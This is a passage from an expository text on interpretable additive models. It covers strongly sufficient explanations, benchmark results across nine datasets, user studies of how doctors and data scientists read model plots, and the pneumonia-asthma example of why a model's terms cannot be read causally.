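A stricter guarantee is easier to check. Refaeli and colleagues call a set of features strongly sufficient if the decision holds even when the values of the free features are chosen separately for each term. Two terms that share a free feature may then get different values for it, which is impossible with a real input.

Their example has three yes/no features, two pair terms and a constant of zero. The current input is (1, 0, 1), and the candidate explanation fixes $x_1$ and $x_3$, leaving $x_2$ free:

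| | $f_{12}$ | $f_{23}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 0$ in both terms | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ in both terms | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 0$ in $f_{12}$ and 1 in $f_{23}$ | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The score is 1 for either value of $x_2$, so the set is sufficient. It isn't strongly sufficient, because the impossible mixture in the last row gives −4. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, since real inputs are the special case in which every term uses the same feature values.

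Strong sufficiency, like unpurified contributions, depends on how the model is split into terms. Subtracting $5x_2$ from $f_{12}$ and adding it to $f_{23}$ changes no prediction. But with $x_1$ and $x_3$ fixed at 1, the terms then equal −2 and 3 for both values of $x_2$, so the same set becomes strongly sufficient. Ordinary sufficiency is unaffected because it depends only on the function.

The advantage of the stricter condition is that the losses of different terms add up again. The search works as follows:

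1. For every term and every choice of its features to leave free, use a verifier to find a lower and an upper bound on the term's loss. A pair term has four such choices and a term with four features has 16.
2. Use an optimisation program to find the smallest set of fixed features that keeps the total loss within the margin, once with the upper bounds and once with the lower bounds.
3. If both answers have the same size, return the set found with the upper bounds. Otherwise, halve the uncertain intervals and repeat.

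The upper bounds ensure that the resulting set is strongly sufficient, and the lower bounds show that no smaller one exists. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the model's size.

### Merging connected features

If the model has few interactions, the search can find a smallest explanation in the ordinary sense. Refaeli and colleagues link any two features that share a term, then merge all features that are connected directly or through others. If age interacts with blood pressure and blood pressure with blood sugar, the three form one group, and all their terms become a single function. In the example above, all three features merge, so $x_2$ can no longer have two values at once.

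No two groups share a feature, so when each feature has its own range, all the groups' worst cases can occur in the same input. Strong and ordinary sufficiency are then equivalent, and the search returns a smallest explanation of the original model.

The work within a group grows exponentially with its size, so the groups have to be small. Groups can be large even when the interactions are of low order. For example, 29 pairs can link 30 features in a single chain, and a model that contains all possible pairs always puts every feature in one group.

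To see whether small groups arise in practice, Refaeli and colleagues used SIAN, the method described earlier that selects interactions from a trained network. On two medical datasets, with 8 and 13 features, no group had more than four features, and the search solved every case. The additive models were 2.6 and 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the networks.

### Explanations on nine datasets

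Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on models with pairs. One set of models included all possible pairs and used strong sufficiency. The other included few enough pairs to keep the merged groups small. Continuous features could move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows the average size of an explanation as a percentage of all features:

| Dataset | Few pairs: merged groups | Few pairs: greedy, fixed order | Few pairs: greedy, by sensitivity | All pairs: strong sufficiency | All pairs: better greedy search |
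|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 19.5 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 45.2 |
| Bicycle rentals | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Breast cancer | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| California housing | 15.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 19.7 | 16.0 |
| COMPAS | 19.7 | 31.5 | 23.7 | 50.6 | 39.9 |
| Diabetes | 8.8 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| German Credit | 31.3 | 66.3 | 54.8 | 64.9 | 73.9 |
| Heart disease | 18.9 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 29.1 | 27.1 |
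| Home-equity loans | 21.1 | 55.2 | 62.3 | 38.4 | 72.0 |

With merged groups, the explanations were the smallest on all nine datasets. On German Credit, they included about six of the 20 features, compared with 13 and 11 for the greedy searches. Part of this gap is probably due to greedy search being slow. In a fixed order, it took 51 minutes per applicant on average, close to the one-hour limit, so many runs may have stopped before trying to free every feature. The gap was smaller where greedy search finished quickly. On California housing, it was 0.1 percentage points, and greedy search took 10 seconds instead of 50.

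Strong sufficiency gave smaller explanations than both greedy searches on four datasets and larger ones than both on three. It was usually much faster. Its advantage in size, where it had one, may depend on which search it is compared with. On the income data, VeriX+, a more efficient search for irreducible explanations, gave explanations with an average size of 25.5%, practically the same as strong sufficiency. VeriX+ took a median of 332 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for strong sufficiency.

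For two datasets with eight features, Refaeli and colleagues could also try every set of features in order of size. The smallest sufficient explanations averaged 0.62 features for diabetes and 1.26 for California housing, and the strongly sufficient ones averaged 0.82 and 1.57. The stricter condition therefore made the explanations between a quarter and a third larger on average.

In one case from Refaeli and colleagues, the model predicts that a patient has no heart disease. Their search returned five features: the type of chest pain, the resting electrocardiogram, angina during exercise, the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram and thalassemia status. Greedy search returned eight. They add that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their search used strong sufficiency, so it rules out only smaller strongly sufficient sets. An ordinary explanation with four features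 might still exist.

Adding interactions sometimes made explanations smaller. On COMPAS, the average explanation shrank from 3.7 features in the model with only main effects to 2.6 in the model with a few pairwise interactions. On the bicycle data, it grew from 1.7 to 2.8. Computing an explanation took much longer on both datasets, increasing from a few seconds at most to 40 seconds on COMPAS and about four minutes on the bicycle data.

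### What the range leaves out

These explanations are small partly because the continuous features were allowed to change very little. On the breast cancer data, the average explanation contains 1.6% of the 30 features, or about half a feature, so many explanations must be empty. An empty explanation means that no permitted change can overturn the decision. A doctor can learn from it that the patient is not close to the model's threshold, but not which measurements are responsible. The heart patient's explanation contains five features, all categorical, and none of the dataset's five continuous ones. If blood pressure can change by only a tenth of a standard deviation, that change can barely affect the score, however much blood pressure contributes to it.

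When Refaeli and colleagues let the continuous features of the heart data vary over their full range, the average strongly sufficient explanation grew from about four of the 13 features (29%) to about eight (61%). The search still solved 60 of the 61 cases. They tried this only on the heart data.

Wide ranges also include combinations that never occur, such as a latitude and longitude that put a Californian house in the sea. An explanation may have to fix latitude only because some point in the ocean would change the decision. Excluding unrealistic inputs could make explanations smaller, but it makes them harder to find. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that explanation problems that are easy for a linear classifier become NP-hard when a second linear classifier decides which inputs count as realistic.

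The method soon becomes impractical as the order increases. On the bicycle data, the average time per explanation rose from about four minutes at order 2 to 15 minutes at order 3. At order 4, which allowed the largest groups and gave the highest accuracy, the search solved only 31.8% of the cases within an hour. The solved cases were probably the easier ones, so the average of 3.4 features at order 4 may understate the true size of the explanations.

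## What people can learn from reading the model

The guarantees in the previous section come from a computer search, but most users of an additive model look at plots of its terms. What they learn depends on how well they read the plots and what they think the plots describe.

### Curves, heat maps and slices

A main effect appears as a curve, with the feature's values along the bottom and its contribution up the side. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the curve for age is flat until 50, rises slowly until 66 and then steeply, and levels off towards 90. It has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. To show how reliable these details are, Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew bars showing how much the curve varied. The bars are fairly narrow around 67, so that jump may be real. They are wide above 90 because few patients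 are that old, so the drop after 100 is probably due to chance.

A pair term needs a heat map, or two curves if one of its features is yes/no. In the pneumonia model's term for age and cancer, the contribution falls with age for patients with cancer and rises with age for those without it. To see how risk changes with age among cancer patients, a reader has to add the main effect of age, which rises, to the falling contribution from the pair term.

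No single picture can show a function of three numerical features. One can hold one feature at a few values and draw a heat map of the other two for each, but ten values mean ten heat maps for one term, and a function of four features would need a hundred. In Friedman's simulated function from the first section, the joint effect of $x_4$ and $x_5$ changes sign as $x_6$ passes −0.2, and the heat maps would reveal this only if they included values of $x_6$ on both sides of that point. Enouen and Liu note that allowing such terms raises the question of when to stop adding higher orders.

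### Reading one plot

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors can read such plots. They trained a model with pairwise interactions to predict deaths in intensive care and showed eight of its 68 terms to twelve doctors at a German university hospital. Four were plotted as curves and four as heat maps, and two of each contradicted medical knowledge.

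After a ten-minute video introduction, the doctors read values off the plots correctly 91% of the time. They were right 83% of the time on yes/no questions about each function, such as whether risk is lowest at a respiratory rate of around 20. Guessing would give 50%, so someone who knew two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 83%. The doctors did about as well with heat maps as with curves. They complained most often about heat maps with faint patterns and about functions that fluctuated with small changes in a feature.

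Hegselmann and colleagues also recorded how certain the doctors were. The median answer was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, but certainty did not closely follow accuracy. Medical specialists judged more statements correctly than doctors with a research background (89% against 82%) but felt less certain.

The doctors also decided which of the eight terms they would keep in the model. Their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some kept most terms and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others accepted only terms that matched their medical knowledge.

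### Combining several terms

In a pairwise model of bicycle rentals, the hour appears in one curve and seven heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* calculates how moving from 8 to 10 a.m. changes this model's predictions on working days. For nine cases in ten, predicted rentals fall by between 257 and 430. To find the change for a single case, a reader has to look up two values in each of the eight plots and add up the differences. CALM, which replaces heat maps with separate curves for different conditions, gives a fall of 353 on every working day.

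The same work includes a study with 25 people, 13 of whom described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning. They answered questions about how the hour changes the predictions, once using CALM's curves and once using a main effect with heat maps. They were right 54% of the time with the curves and 34% with the heat maps. Expertise did not help with the heat maps. The 13 advanced or expert participants scored 31% with them and 65% with the curves. The study did not balance the order of the two parts or the datasets, so practice may explain some of the difference.

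These results seem to conflict with those of Hegselmann and colleagues, who found that doctors handled heat maps well. But the doctors answered questions about one plot at a time, while the questions about bicycles required adding several plots together, which may be harder than reading each one.

Dubey and colleagues tested how well people can use a short list of contributions. Each participant studied explanations of eight bird photographs, four for each of two species. The participant then saw explanations of five new photographs, without the photographs themselves, and guessed which species the model had chosen. There were 150 participants per experiment, and each explanation listed the seven most important terms:

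| Explanation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| SPAM with pairs | 71% |
| Linear model | 67% |
| LIME, applied to a neural network | 65% |

On average, 3.1 of SPAM's seven terms were pairs, so its explanations included about ten features instead of seven. To check whether this explained SPAM's lead, Dubey and colleagues varied the number of terms shown for SPAM and LIME. Accuracy peaked at seven terms for both and fell with more, so showing extra features does not by itself improve accuracy.

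The percentages include only people who answered the first of the five questions correctly, which someone guessing would do half the time. Dubey and colleagues conclude that pairs are the best compromise between accuracy and interpretability. However, no participant saw a term with three features, so the study cannot show that such terms are harder to use.

Real models can have far more than seven terms. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 4,456 terms, to predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They sort the terms by their contribution for one patient and show the largest instead of showing every plot. For a patient with a 93% predicted probability of returning, four of the top six terms count earlier hospital stays over different periods. The six contributions add up to 1.49 in log-odds, only 30% of the 4.95 needed to get from the average rate of 8.9%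 to 93%. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction. They estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for a given patient, which is still many more than the seven that worked best in the bird study.

### Trusting the plots too much

People who build models for a living might be expected to read them more critically. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. Six of them used InterpretML's additive model with only main effects, and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. Kaur and colleagues had built six common problems into the task:

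| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994, but the model was for current use | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to suggest improvements | 8 |
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of some high earners | 4 |
| Two features recorded the same education | 3 |
| Weekly working hours were in arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

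The replaced ages produced a spike at 38 in the age plot. One participant with the additive model noticed and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7 on average, but they typically noticed only two or three of the six problems.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those who used the additive model correctly answered more questions about the plots than those who used SHAP, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. This favours additive models, although the two groups saw different models as well as different plots.

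Half of the participants saw manipulated charts, with the names of the most and least important features swapped. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they used the additive model. But they were no more likely than the other participants to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants gave a rating above neutral.

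Only 1.9% of participants accurately described the score axis on single-feature plots, and nearly half misunderstood it completely. Many mistook the scores for predictions or for the labels in the data. The log-odds scale may be part of the problem. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable* (2024) reports a user study in which logistic models gave limited and misleading explanations, and proposes linearised additive models as a remedy.

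In the survey, participants' stated confidence still correlated with their accuracy, at 0.49. Participants with more experience in machine learning read the plots better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. A newer study did not find that experienced participants read plots better. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP plots of a model trained on data about the *Titanic*'s passengers. On ten questions, the novices scored 81% and the experts 74%, with nearly equal confidence. The gap is small compared with the variation within each group, so it doesn't show that novices read better. But Naqvi and colleagues observed that novices inspected the plots thoroughly while experts skimmed them, which suggests that experience alone does not ensure careful reading.

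Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which showing people a model's inner workings could make them more likely to follow its mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in. It did not change how willing they were to follow the model overall. People also found models with few features easier to predict.

### The asthma term

The pneumonia model illustrates a different problem, because its readers understood the asthma plot. The original project in the 1990s was meant to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later used covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died.

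Asthmatics in the data died less often because hospitals treated them more intensively. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that they tended to seek care sooner. The rule-based system and logistic regression both learned the association between asthma and lower mortality, and the additive model learned it two decades later.

The 1990s team used logistic regression instead of the neural networks, because it could simply change the weight for asthma. But logistic regression was less accurate. On one dataset, it ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor 77% of the time, compared with 86% for the networks. The additive model with pairs removed this trade-off. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, it scored 85.8%, ahead of random forests at 84.6% and logistic regression at 84.3%.

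The model's plots also revealed problems that the earlier team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) adds heart disease to the list and explains that the team missed the problems with chest pain and heart disease because the rule-based system had learned no rules about either. The curve for heart rate exposed a quirk in the records, where 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0 and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered normal rates as 0.

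A hospital could read the asthma term correctly and still cause deaths by acting on it. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care but 20% would die at home, and that 10% of other patients die. Because the asthmatics in the records received intensive care, the model predicts a 5% risk for them, which is lower than the risk for other patients. This prediction is accurate as long as hospitals treat asthmatics as before. If a hospital uses it to send them home, their risk rises to 20%.

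The plot shows what the model does, and the records show that asthmatics died less often. Asthma may even have caused some of these survivals by prompting doctors to give better care. But the decision to admit a patient depends on what would happen to that same patient at home, and the records contain little evidence about that because asthmatics usually went to hospital.

Editing the asthma term does not reveal asthmatics' real risk at home either. With the term at zero, the model would predict the same risk for asthmatics as for otherwise similar patients, about 10% in the example, which is half their real risk at home. An expert can give the term a positive value, but has to get that value from outside the data. Experts may also disagree about which terms need editing, as the doctors in Hegselmann and colleagues' study did. Experts noticed the asthma term because it contradicted what they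 knew, and they would be much more likely to overlook a wrong term that looked plausible.

### What a causal reading requires

Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves causally, because adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves of correlated features. They say that details such as the jump at 67 could come from overfitting, or from correlations or interactions with other variables, including unmeasured ones. The jump could also be real, for example because people retire and change their health insurance at about that age.

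In the readmission model, a feature can raise the predicted risk without causing readmission. For one high-risk patient, the six largest contributions all come from drugs, including several used in chemotherapy and one for the nausea it causes. High doses suggest that the patient has a cancer that is not responding well to treatment. Withholding the drugs would lower the predicted risk, but it would not make the patient healthier.

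Under stronger assumptions, the terms of an additive model can describe causes. Enouen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models*, assume that each variable is a sum of functions of its direct causes, plus noise:

$$x_j = \sum_S f_{S \to j}(x_S) + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $S$ runs over groups of direct causes that act together on $x_j$. If every group contains a single cause, there are no interactions. If one group contains all the causes, they can interact in any way. The theory requires three conditions:

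- The data include all the relevant variables, so no hidden factor influences several of them.
- The causes form no loops, so no variable influences itself through others.
- The noise terms are independent of one another and are simply added.

With continuous variables, these conditions generally let us identify which variables cause which, and which causes interact. Suppose $y = x^3 + \varepsilon$ and the noise is independent of $x$. A curve that predicts $y$ from $x$ then leaves errors unrelated to $x$, but a curve that predicts $x$ from $y$ usually leaves errors that depend on $y$, so we can tell that this direction is wrong. The test fails in special cases, such as a straight-line relationship between normally distributed variables, where both directions fit equally well. The argument goes back to a 2008 paper by Patrik Hoyer and others, and Enouen and colleagues extend it to several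 interacting causes.

The result proven for categorical variables is weaker. The data narrow the possibilities to a class of causal structures, but may not determine the direction of some effects.

Higher-order causes are hard to find even when the conditions hold, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of variables in a term. In Enouen and colleagues' experiments on simple synthetic data, their method improved on existing ones, but most algorithms struggled to capture higher-order interactions.

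Hospital records are unlikely to meet the conditions. A doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks can affect the treatment and also reflects the patient's chances of survival, but none of the 46 features in the pneumonia data records it. The features also leave out the treatment, so even a valid causal model could only give the overall effect of having asthma, including the extra care that asthma brings. Estimating the effect of sending a patient home would require data that show who went home and include comparable patients who stayed in hospital. A randomised trial would provide such data, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to randomise care for this purpose.

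### Inputs that need their own explanation

A causal reading also requires that the inputs measure what their names suggest. In the bird experiments of Dubey and colleagues, a neural network predicts attributes such as "beak shape" from each photograph, and the additive model takes these predictions as its inputs. This avoids the poor accuracy of additive models on raw pixels, but it makes the inputs depend on a network that people can't interpret.

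Suppose the network is 90% sure that a bird has a hooked beak, and the additive model multiplies this by a weight of 2. The contribution is 1.8, and a reader can check the arithmetic. But the network may have relied on the background or on the bird's general appearance, and the beak may not be hooked. The explanation would then describe the sum correctly but the bird incorrectly. The participants in the bird study could not have noticed this, because they saw only the explanations of the test photographs. Their 71% measures how well they followed the additive model, not whether its attributes were true of the birds.

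Simple statistics can cause a milder form of the problem. Additive models do not take time series directly, so Hegselmann and colleagues summarised 48 hours of measurements by their average and standard deviation. When reading values off the plots, the doctors had the most trouble with the curves for standard deviations. The problem is milder because a doctor can look up how to calculate a standard deviation, while a network's attribute has no such definition.

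The remaining check is to compare the attributes with labels from people. This was possible for the dataset of 200 bird species because its photographs came with such labels. A larger dataset of 1,486 species had no attribute labels, so Dubey and colleagues used the network trained on the smaller dataset to predict them. The additive model's accuracy shows that the predicted attributes help to tell the species apart, but not that each attribute matches its name.
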